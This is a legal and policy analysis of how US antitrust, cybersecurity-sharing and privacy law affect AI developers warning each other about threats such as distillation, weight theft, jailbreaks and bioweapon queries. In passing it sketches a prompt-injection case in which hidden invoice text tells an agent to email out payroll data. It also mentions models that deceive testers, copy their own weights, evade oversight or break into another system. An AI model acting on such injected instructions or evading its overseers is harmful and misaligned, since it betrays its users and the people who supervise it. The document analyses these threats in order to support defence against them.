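Antitrust law is part of what keeps AI developers from sharing. It is a serious obstacle if they want to agree to delay a release, and a much smaller one if they only want to warn each other about attacks. They also have commercial reasons for keeping warnings to themselves, which an antitrust exemption would not remove.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

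Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. It applies only when two or more companies agree on something. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not break section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they produce, a court will normally rule against them without considering the agreement's possible benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites an appeals court that thought even considering the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme would be a legal error.

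Courts judge most other agreements, including most information sharing, under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A company may well win such a case, but doing so can take years and a lot of expert evidence.

Safety is a weak justification for restricting competition because antitrust law requires the benefits to be competitive ones. In the leading case, from 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

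Judges also know that companies can use safety as a pretext for excluding competitors. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep competing plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

Courts can still consider safety if it makes a product better. Two developers could argue that exchanging information about jailbreaks gives customers more reliable models, which is the kind of benefit that courts accept. The argument is much harder to make for an agreement to delay a release, because customers have to wait for the product.

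### Four things developers might do together

Suppose OpenAI notices malware sending the same odd request to its models and shares the wording with Google. The antitrust risk is very low, because the wording resembles the malware signatures that the 2014 antitrust statement treated as harmless to share. If the wording also counts as a cyber threat indicator, the 2015 Act exempts the exchange from antitrust law.

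Exchanging test results is a little riskier. If Anthropic tells Google that an unreleased model is good at designing toxins, Google also learns something about how capable the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale. Felstead notes that a competitor with access to unreleased models could infer commercially sensitive information. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The companies could reduce the risk by leaving out release dates and business plans. Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and even building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

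The antitrust risk rises sharply if the companies jointly block a customer. If three developers agreed to close all the accounts of a reseller they suspected of helping a Chinese company copy their models, that would be a group boycott. Courts sometimes condemn boycotts per se, especially when the companies involved control something the target needs to compete, and only a few companies sell access to the strongest models. An innocent reseller would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than a proven copier.

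The companies could instead share their evidence and each decide separately what to do. If all three then closed the accounts, the reseller would have to show that they had agreed to do so, since similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement. This may be why members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have been willing to discuss how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

Agreeing to delay a release carries the most antitrust risk because it looks like a limit on output, but there can be good reasons for a delay. Just Security gives the example of several companies with equally capable models that want to give only trusted partners early access, so that Chinese developers cannot copy the models yet. One company cannot prevent this copying alone, because the developers could copy a competitor's model instead. A company might also be willing to give the government 90 days with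 a new model instead of 30, but only if its rivals did the same.

How the companies arrange a delay matters a great deal. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Alaga and Schuett in 2023, in which developers pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily and without any agreement, there is little antitrust risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court might well treat it as illegal per se.
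- If each developer makes a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, one company's failed test still stops another company's work. The auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- If a law or regulation requires the pause, complying does not violate antitrust law.

### Why developers say they are worried

The best evidence that antitrust fears matter is the June testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, about the missing discussion of countermeasures. The transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Meserole raised the subject himself when a congressman asked about Chinese models. He suggested that there was "some low hanging fruit" in fixing the problem.

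His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), was milder. He asked for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to the government. Antitrust was one of several legal concerns he raised, and he did not ask for an exemption.

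In a 2024 submission to a Commerce Department agency, Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current antitrust law allows. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action, and employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't collaborate more. The article also cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious legal teams would not let ordinary employees cooperate much with competitors.

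These accounts are consistent, but they all come from companies that would benefit from looser rules or from people who favor changing the law. Private remarks also cannot be checked. Meserole's testimony is stronger because he was speaking to Congress and said that a specific conversation had not happened.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. They did not publish a replacement, which made the law harder to interpret. According to Cadwalader's *In a Once in a Generation Opportunity*, the agencies said in a joint statement that the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis.

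The guidelines had probably offered leading AI developers little protection. They included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would presume lawful. One covered collaborators whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent, and another covered research projects that had at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI companies, which are too few and too large. The companies' lawyers therefore probably lost only a general explanation of how the agencies analyzed collaborations.

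### The slowdown lawsuit

Even if the federal government supported sharing, AI developers could still be sued. State attorneys general can sue under federal or state antitrust law, and businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases.

Four consumers filed an antitrust case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in California on September 18, 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

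*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the evidence in the case is unusual. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on what executives said in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

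A lawyer reading this complaint might advise a company not to ask for legal protection in public, let alone cooperate before getting it. But the case concerns an alleged slowdown, the riskiest of the four acts. It does not show that anyone would sue over a warning about malware, and filing a complaint is much easier than winning the case.

The same events also suggest that antitrust fears have not stopped the companies from working together. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three competitors were working on steps to address safety problems. They had no antitrust exemption at the time.

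### Is antitrust just an excuse?

Some critics think companies exaggerate the antitrust risk of sharing information. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Industry's push for expanding info-sharing liability protections meets resistance*, Avery Gardiner, then a competition specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said she was skeptical when companies blamed their antitrust lawyers for keeping them from sharing. "Let's pressure-test that a little," she said. She was talking about cybersecurity and mobile networks, but it is also useful to test this explanation when AI developers give it.

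The historical record offers little support for the companies' claim. Federal antitrust enforcers are not known to have ever acted against companies for sharing security information. There may have been no cases because companies avoided anything that might have provoked one, but ISACs openly exchanged warnings for years before the 2015 Act, and nobody is known to have stopped them.

Several antitrust specialists also think current law leaves room for cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more freedom to do joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead favors new legal protection but also thinks courts would probably uphold most collaboration under the rule of reason. He worries that legal teams will say no anyway, because they compare the cost of an investigation with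 benefits that largely go to other people.

The developers' plan to share signs of Chinese copying through the FMF also suggests that their lawyers allow some sharing. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called the plan a strong first step but thought the companies would need more explicit government oversight to go further.

The fight over a slowdown has made it harder to discuss sharing separately. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quoted FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Speaking for himself, Ferguson worried that the combination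 would protect established companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

These objections are much stronger against a pact to slow down, which could protect the companies' profits, than against sharing a list of fraudulent accounts, which mainly helps them catch fraud. The companies could still abuse such a list to shut out a legitimate competitor.

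### What a company loses by sharing

A simpler explanation for developers' silence is that a company gains by receiving warnings and loses by giving them. Economists studied this problem when ISACs were new.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that spend money on security and can learn from each other. Sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, but it also gives each a reason to spend less and rely on what others discover. Unless something rewards companies for contributing, each will try to take information without giving any, and all will spend too little on security.

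A small example shows why a company might be tempted not to share. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each discover one new kind of attack a month. A warning is worth $3 million to the company that receives it. Sending one costs the sender $1 million, which covers staff time, the risk of a leak and the lost advantage over a competitor that would otherwise face the attack unprepared. The table gives each company's monthly gain or loss.

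| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains $2 million, B gains $2 million | A loses $1 million, B gains $3 million |
| A withholds | A gains $3 million, B loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is $1 million better off withholding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 million if both had shared.

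Suppose the companies' lawyers put the expected antitrust cost of each warning at $500,000, bringing the total cost of sharing to $1.5 million. An exemption would remove that $500,000, but withholding would still be $1 million better, so neither company would change its behavior.

The result can change if the companies deal with each other every month. Suppose each stops sending warnings once the other fails to send one. A company that withholds a warning saves $1 million that month but loses $2 million in every later month, so it has a good reason to keep sharing. This is one way a membership group such as an ISAC or the FMF can work without a change in the law, provided members can see who contributes.

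A large enough legal risk would still prevent sharing. If the sender's lawyers estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that a warning leads to a $2.5 billion judgment, the expected legal cost is $2.5 million. That brings the total cost of sending the warning to $3.5 million, which is more than the warning is worth to the recipient. No arrangement would then leave both companies better off, but an antitrust exemption could make sharing worthwhile by removing the legal risk. A risk that high seems very unlikely for an attack signature, but more plausible for a joint decision to block customers or delay a product.

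Competition between the companies does not necessarily make sharing less attractive. Gal-Or and Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), modeled two companies that choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then compete on price. In their model, sharing was more valuable when the companies' products were closer substitutes, and larger companies benefited more. Sharing and investment also reinforced each other, whereas in the earlier model sharing reduced the incentive to invest.

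The difference arises partly because customers in the second model reward better security. It is unclear how much AI customers reward it. A bank choosing an AI system may care a lot about security, but many users probably care more about price and capability. If the second model applies to AI, the biggest developers have the most to gain from sharing, which is consistent with the FMF's membership.

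Distillation best separates the two explanations. If a Chinese developer copies B's model, it can use the copy to compete with A as well. Suppose that A's warning lets B shut out the copier, and that this is worth $2 million to A. Sending the warning still costs $1 million, so A comes out ahead even if B never sends anything back, which makes free riding a poor explanation for silence in this case.

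Yet Meserole said antitrust had stopped a conversation on this subject, which makes his account more believable. A company might also stay quiet to hide its detection methods or avoid embarrassment, but Anthropic published the number of fraudulent accounts it had found. Antitrust fears probably do hold back a joint response to distillation, though reluctance to help a competitor could by itself explain much of the silence about jailbreaks and ordinary misuse.

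### Could guidance solve the problem?

The easiest remedy would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain what they allow. In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Just Security lists several organizations that used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI security, including the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

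The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that in July the agencies were still working on the guidelines. They had issued nothing specific to AI security by August, and no replacement for the 2000 guidelines appears to have come out since. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that in September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That position is reasonable for an enforcer, but it gives a company's lawyer little guidance.

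Antitrust experts tend to prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them in November how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One panelist noted that guidance is easier to change than a statute. The question was about slowdowns, so the panel might have been more open to an exemption limited to threat information.

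Guidance is easy to change, which is also its main weakness. The agencies withdrew guidelines that had stood for 24 years and did not replace them. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers. It would still help companies share attack signatures and test results, where the law is already fairly favorable and they mainly need reassurance.

### Asking permission in advance

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes what it plans to do, and the department either says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan or declines to give a view. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

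Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for companies facing an urgent threat. This is a good objection to seeking a letter for each warning, but it is less convincing for a standing arrangement. The electricity industry's letter of 2000 covered a general plan, so companies did not have to ask again before each message. The FMF's members spent long enough on their own agreement that they might have had time to seek a letter on it.

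No AI developer is publicly known to have asked for a letter on distillation. This is the best reason to doubt that antitrust law is the main obstacle, because a request would cost little compared with what the companies say they are losing. The companies may have feared that the department would refuse, or that a public request would help plaintiffs, as the waiver request has in *Buist*. A letter would not protect them from those plaintiffs.

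### Using the law on joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, offers more protection than guidance or a letter. It directs courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC owe only the actual damages if they lose, instead of three times that amount. They can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win. These rules apply to private lawsuits and to similar state laws.

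The statute covers joint research, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably cover developers that design tests together or exchange technical measures of how well models resist attack. It is less clear whether a list of suspicious customer accounts would qualify as research.

The first of two main limits is that the rule-of-reason protection applies only to companies making or carrying out a contract. Just Security describes formal contracts as a poor fit for fast-moving security work, but the FMF's six members already have one. They could explore whether it qualifies, or sign another for joint testing.

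The statute also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably would not cover a joint decision to block customers or delay a release. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific safety problems.

A startup outside the FMF could use the research law, but it would need a contract with the larger developers and would have to be named in a notification to the government, which the agencies would publish. A startup could do this to join a long-term testing program. The process would be poorly suited to urgent warnings, such as an alert that someone is currently copying the startup's model.

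## Which AI threats does the 2015 law already cover?

The 2015 Act covers an AI threat when someone is attacking a computer system, including one that runs an AI model. It mostly does not cover people who use a model to cause harm elsewhere, or models that misbehave on their own. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers copying models through paid accounts.

No court is known to have applied the act to an AI threat, and officials have offered very little guidance. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) states the agency's position that the act covers AI-related information "to the extent" that it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure. On this reading, the act's age does not exclude AI, but coverage of a particular threat still depends on how the act defines those two terms. The Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance in November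 2025 without mentioning AI, according to CNAS.

Michael Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could stretch to much of what AI companies need, while the CNAS paper he co-wrote warns that doubt about the act's scope discourages sharing. These positions are compatible because a good argument that the act applies helps a company that has already been sued, but a lawyer deciding whether to approve a warning wants more certainty.

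### Six cases

Whether the law covers an AI threat usually depends on two terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A cybersecurity threat must involve a possible unauthorized effort to harm a computer system or the information on it. A security control is a safeguard against such an effort. The second definition is a problem for AI developers because many of a model's safeguards exist to protect people rather than computers.

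| Case | Does the act cover it? | Main reason | Who holds this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Covered | The thief takes confidential information from a computer system | No named source; it follows from the definitions |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads | Covered | The attacker exploits a weakness in software | CISA's checklist asks for such prompts |
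| Accounts using a model to write malware | Covered for the malware, arguable for the account | Malware threatens computers, but the account may not be needed to describe it | No named source; it follows from the definitions |
| Large-scale distillation through paid accounts | Arguable | The copier may only be breaking terms of service | CNAS and Daniel want the law to cover it explicitly |
| A user seeking help with a biological weapon | Outside | The threat is to people, not to a computer system | No named source on the act itself; CISA excludes risks to life from its playbook |
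| A model that deceives its testers | Outside in most cases | Nobody is attacking a system | No named source on the act itself; CISA excludes AI safety from its playbook |

The playbook's exclusions are limited evidence of what the act covers, because they describe what the agency wants to receive through one program, and the agency did not present them as an interpretation of the act.

The 2015 law most clearly covers the theft of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has broken the confidentiality of the developer's system. The developer can tell its competitors how the thief got in and what was taken, because the law's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes a description of stolen information.

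For the second case, suppose a company's AI agent reads incoming invoices, and one contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to email out the payroll file. The company could share the hidden text, the sender's address and a description of what the agent did, because the indicator definition covers any method of exploiting a security vulnerability. Another part of the definition covers tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, but an AI agent may not count as a "user".

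Malware is harder because the AI developer has two kinds of evidence. The program and the internet address that controls it are ordinary indicators. The customer's email address and requests qualify only if others need them to describe or identify the threat. A competitor probably needs the email address if the customer is likely to open an account there. But some people who ask for malware are testing their own employer's defenses, and the definition of a threat excludes writing about hacking that the First Amendment protects.

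The same problem affects jailbreaks. A prompt that makes a model write ransomware gets around a safeguard that protects other people's computers, so a developer can argue that it defeats a security control. The argument is much weaker if the same prompt makes the model explain how to culture a pathogen, because that safeguard protects people's health. So a developer would have good reason to describe the jailbreak by its effect on hacking requests.

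### Is distillation a cybersecurity threat?

The argument against covering distillation is that a copier with a paid account asks questions and gets answers, as every customer does, without breaking into anything or taking the weights. The copier does violate the developer's terms, which forbid using the answers to train a rival model, but the act excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

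A developer's lawyer could use the words "consumer" and "solely" to argue that that exclusion does not apply to some copiers. Large-scale copiers often connect through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, and developers usually sell API access on commercial terms, not consumer ones. A copier that uses false names and stolen payment cards, or returns through a proxy after the developer has blocked it, has not "solely" broken a contract.

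The lawyer would still have to show harm to a system or its information. This is easiest when the copier tries to extract something the developer keeps hidden, such as the model's full reasoning, and hardest when the copier pays on time and patiently collects only ordinary answers. The act would therefore give the weakest protection to warnings about careful copiers, whom a single company is least likely to catch.

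CNAS proposes naming distillation in the act, which would settle whether the law covers it. The proposal would protect the sharing of information about unusual query patterns, API abuse and signs that many accounts are working together to extract answers. CNAS also wants the law to cover defensive techniques and procedures, but the act's definition of a defensive measure already lists both. That addition would matter only if it covered techniques against activities, like distillation, that may not count as cybersecurity threats.

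### Weapons and deceptive models

A customer who asks for help with a biological weapon may be a developer's most dangerous user without threatening the developer's system. In that case, the conversation is not an indicator under the act. The act lets the government use indicators it has received to respond to a specific threat of death, but that permission does not change what counts as an indicator.

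The law might still cover some facts about the customer. If he had hijacked someone else's account to ask his questions, the developer could share how he did it. Competitors would learn how to protect their accounts, but they might not learn that the hijacker wanted a weapon.

A model that deceives its testers is outside the act for a different reason. Deception can leave every computer working as its owner intended. A developer could argue that a model's tendency to hide its abilities is a "security vulnerability", since the term includes any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. That argument works only if the test protects a computer system. A test of whether the model will copy its own weights to an outside server might qualify, but a test of whether it flatters users would not.

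The act fits much better once a model breaks into another system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat requires an action that may lead to an unauthorized effort against a system, but not a human attacker. The developer could share the method of entry and the weakness that made it possible. It would be harder to justify sharing an account of why the model behaved that way as necessary to describe the threat.

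### More questions than the act protects

The agency's playbook has a checklist for reporting attacks on AI systems. It includes ordinary indicators, such as internet addresses and file hashes, as well as the adversarial prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. Including the prompt is good evidence that the agency regards at least some prompts as indicators.

CISA also asks for the model's architecture, any known information about its training data, the estimated number of people affected, and whether the harm was financial or reputational. Some of these details may be needed to understand a particular attack, but others would not be. The playbook warns that the act does not protect information outside the two definitions, so a developer that answered every question could disclose its own failings without protection in the same email as a protected warning. The agency accepts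 incomplete checklists, and a cautious lawyer would leave several questions unanswered.

### What the House would change

The House's renewal text deals with AI more directly. It began as the *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), or WIMWIG Act. In June 2026, Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in a package released by the House Armed Services Committee (2026). The House passed the defense bill, including a WIMWIG renewal, by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*.

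Luttrell's text would change these definitions:

| Part of the definitions | Current law | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator: method of attack | Defeating a security control | Defeating or compromising one |
| Indicator: security vulnerability | Any security vulnerability | Specifies that this includes vulnerabilities in technologies on the White House's critical and emerging technologies list, "such as artificial intelligence", which may be in a software or hardware supply chain |
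| Indicator: tricking a user | Leads the user to enable the defeat of a control | Defeat or compromise |
| Indicator: harm from an incident | Includes a description of stolen information | Stolen or compromised information |
| Security vulnerability | Could help defeat a control | Could help defeat or compromise one |
| Information system | Includes industrial control systems | Includes operational technology more generally, meaning computers that run physical equipment |

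The new wording would help with attacks that damage a model without stealing anything. Suppose someone slips false examples into a developer's training data so that the finished model ignores one kind of malware. The developer can already describe this as harm from an incident, but the words "or compromised" would make that description easier to defend. The reference to AI would also reassure lawyers who doubt that a weakness in a model could count as a vulnerability.

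Luttrell's text would not bring any of the excluded cases into the act. It leaves the definitions of a cybersecurity threat, a cybersecurity purpose and a security control unchanged. A vulnerability in an AI model would still have to threaten a security control, so a model's tendency to explain nerve agents would not qualify. The text also keeps the exclusion for consumer terms and does not mention distillation.

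Some of the other amendments may matter more to developers. The government could give one-time access to classified information to people chosen by companies that own or operate AI. The 2025 version offered this only for critical infrastructure. Companies would not waive any intellectual property protection by sharing with the federal government, whereas the current law mentions only trade secrets. A developer with millions of conversations to search could not find and remove personal details by hand. The amendments would confirm that a company may use AI to do this before it shares an indicator, provided that it deploys the AI strictly for cybersecurity.

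### Customers' conversations

A retailer that discovers malware on its checkout systems can warn others without revealing anything about its customers, but an AI developer often can't, because the suspect is a customer and the evidence is what that customer typed.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a program that encrypts every file on a hospital's network and deletes the backups. The chatbot's developer has his request, the program, his email address and his IP address, along with four months of his other conversations, many of them about his custody dispute.

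The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, treats what a customer writes differently from records about who the customer is. Its rules also depend on who receives the information:

| Information | Another company | The government |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer wrote | Generally forbidden | Generally forbidden without a warrant or other legal demand |
| The customer's name, email address and similar records | Generally allowed | Generally forbidden without a legal demand |

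Besides the exception for protecting its own rights or property, a provider can disclose information if the customer consents. It can also voluntarily give the government messages and records if it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. This emergency exception would cover a man who seemed about to release a poison, but it less clearly covers someone who has spent weeks asking how to make one. It also does not let the provider send his messages to a competitor.

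Paraphrasing the conversation does not solve the problem, because the law defines a message's contents to include its substance and meaning. A developer could therefore give a competitor the man's email address but might not be allowed to say that he had asked for ransomware. A list of addresses without reasons would be nearly useless, because the recipient could not tell a suspected terrorist from a customer who had failed to pay.

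It is unclear, though, whether this law covers chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for companies that carry people's messages to each other or store and process data for customers. A chatbot company answers the man's request itself rather than passing it to another person, so it might count as the intended recipient, who can consent to disclosure. The rules for storage and processing companies also depend partly on whether the company may look at the data for its own purposes, and many AI developers reserve a right to review conversations. These are good arguments for a developer, but it would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a judge agreed.

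A developer's own promises also complicate sharing. Its privacy policy may allow it to report crimes to the police but not mention warning competitors. A business customer may have negotiated strict confidentiality or an agreement that the developer keeps no conversations. If the developer breaks a privacy promise, the customer may sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat the breach as a deceptive practice.

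### Does the 2015 Act override these rules?

The 2015 law overrides the Stored Communications Act, but only for cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Its permission to share these makes no exception for messages. If a user's request to an AI model is necessary to describe a ransomware threat, the model's developer can send the exact words of the request to a competitor or the government.

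The developer could share only part of the file. The program is plainly an indicator. The request probably is too, especially if other developers can search their own records for the same wording. The email address can stay if a competitor could use it to recognize the user. The developer must remove the details of his custody dispute because it knows they are personal information unrelated to the threat. It should also remove the name of the hospital employee he mentioned in another conversation, unless that person was a target of the attack.

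The act leaves contracts in force, and its liability shield may not protect a company that breaks one. A developer could avoid most of the uncertainty by changing its terms to allow threat sharing with other companies. This would be harder with large business customers, who negotiate their own terms. The act also cannot override foreign privacy laws, which matters for companies with customers in Europe.

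The 2015 law's protections do not extend to sharing information about a user who wants a biological weapon. His conversation is not a cyber threat indicator, so the developer is still bound by its own promises and by the Stored Communications Act, to the extent that act covers chatbots. The developer can close his account and, in an emergency, call the FBI, but it has no federal safe harbor if it warns the company he will probably try next.

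### Police, rivals and innocent customers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else and that police should need a warrant to read those conversations. A warrant requirement protects users when police ask for a chat log, but much less when a company volunteers one, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not restrict a private company that searches its own records.

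Civil liberties groups raised the same objection to the 2015 bill. Its sponsors replied that the bill covered only a narrow kind of data. That reply is reasonable for malware fingerprints but weak for chat logs, because one log can reveal a customer's illness, debts and political opinions along with the few messages that raised concern.

Developers can also misread what they find. A novelist may ask how a character would poison a reservoir, and a toxicologist may ask nearly the same thing for work. In 2021 Google closed a father's accounts after its software flagged a photograph of his young son that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the accounts. If Google had shared its suspicion with other companies, he might have lost his accounts with them too.

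Unlike the police, a competitor that receives a chat log would want its information about another company's customers and what they use AI for. If the customer is a business, its questions may reveal an unreleased product. The 2015 Act reduces this danger by limiting what companies can send and requiring recipients to respect the sender's restrictions. A sharing scheme for AI misuse would need firmer limits, because its warnings would contain more information that a competitor could exploit.

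### How banks share suspicions about customers

Banks had a similar problem with money launderers. A customer might deposit cash at one bank, move it to a second and send it abroad from a third, so each bank saw only an ordinary transaction. Congress addressed this in 2001 with section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act.

The section lets banks and other financial institutions tell each other about people, organizations and countries they suspect of money laundering or terrorist activity. To take part, a bank first notifies the Treasury, and it renews the notice every year. Before sharing, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has given notice too. The recipient must keep the information confidential, and can use it only to identify or report suspicious activity, decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or meet related legal duties.

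A bank that follows these rules is not liable under federal or state law, or under a contract, for sharing the information or for failing to tell the customer.

| | 2015 Act | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of a warning | An attack or a weakness | A suspected person or organization |
| Customer's identity | Removed if it is unrelated to the threat | Usually the reason for sharing |
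| Promises in contracts | Remain in force | No bar to protected sharing |
| Who can take part | Almost any company | Financial institutions that notify the Treasury |
| Can the recipient use it to close an account? | Yes, for a cybersecurity purpose | Yes, expressly |
| Sharing with the government | Covered by the act | Handled separately, through suspicious activity reports |

Section 314(b) is a better model when the suspect is a customer. A developer that finds a group of accounts copying its model wants to give other developers the names, payment details and network addresses behind them. A developer that finds a customer seeking a pathogen wants to name him before he opens an account elsewhere. A rule like the one for banks would let developers share this information on reasonable suspicion, without having to argue that the customer threatened a computer. The 2015 Act remains the better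 model for hidden instructions and stolen weights, where the useful information is technical and the attacker may not be a customer.

The comparison with banks has limits. The law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, while an AI developer may know only an email address and a payment card, either of which could belong to someone else. Congress has defined the crime of money laundering, but "misuse" may mean whatever a developer's usage policy forbids, which can include legal conduct. Government examiners can also inspect how banks handle shared information, and AI developers have no close equivalent.

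Even with these safeguards, a bank customer can lose an account without learning that another bank's suspicion contributed to the decision, and so have no chance to correct a mistake. An AI developer's customer would face the same risk, and the file might contain far more than payments. A rule based on section 314(b) could reduce that exposure by letting developers share only a name, a short reason and the few messages that support it.

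## What would an AI version of the law say?

Congress already has a draft of an AI version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let AI developers cooperate against six kinds of risk without violating antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, the same day.

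*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, describes the bill as tracking the 2015 Act. This is a fair description of the antitrust exemption, but the bill leaves out most of the Act's other protections. It also goes much further than the Act in one respect, because it would allow competitors to agree to delay or limit their own AI models.

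### The six risks

A covered AI security risk is the potential for any of the following:

- theft, distillation, weaponization, training, development or deployment of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organization that one of them owns, controls or directs, if this poses a significant threat to national security
- substantial help in developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
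- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, with a reasonable likelihood of a significant effect on security or on public health or safety
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system for which they are responsible, including through deceptive or evasive activity
- autonomous improvement of AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
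- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries

The list includes a customer who wants a biological weapon and a model that evades its overseers, two cases that mostly fall outside the 2015 Act. Antitrust law would not stop developers from warning each other about either.

The bill would also settle most of the argument about distillation. Its definition of unauthorized access includes "systematic querying or automated extraction" meant to copy a model's abilities, so it would no longer matter whether the copier had paid for its account. The bill would cover such copying only if one of the four countries were involved or the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other harms. A New York startup that trained a customer-service bot on a rival's answers would probably fall outside the bill.

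A developer often cannot tell who is behind a fake account. But a covered risk is only a "potential", so the developer should not have to prove that the accounts were Chinese before warning a rival. It would have to show that possible Chinese involvement was the danger it had in mind.

The bill would not cover much ordinary AI misuse. It would not protect developers who share information about a gang that uses chatbots to run romance scams. Ransomware would clearly qualify only if it threatened critical infrastructure or counted as an "offensive cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define. Hidden instructions that trick an AI agent into emailing out one company's payroll file would rarely threaten national security, so developers would need the 2015 Act as well, and would do better to rely on it for such attacks.

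The first risk on the list is broad enough to include AI that a Chinese company develops for itself. Two American developers might claim protection for sharing what they know about DeepSeek's next model, even though doing so is close to ordinary research on a competitor.

### Sharing for an "exclusive purpose"

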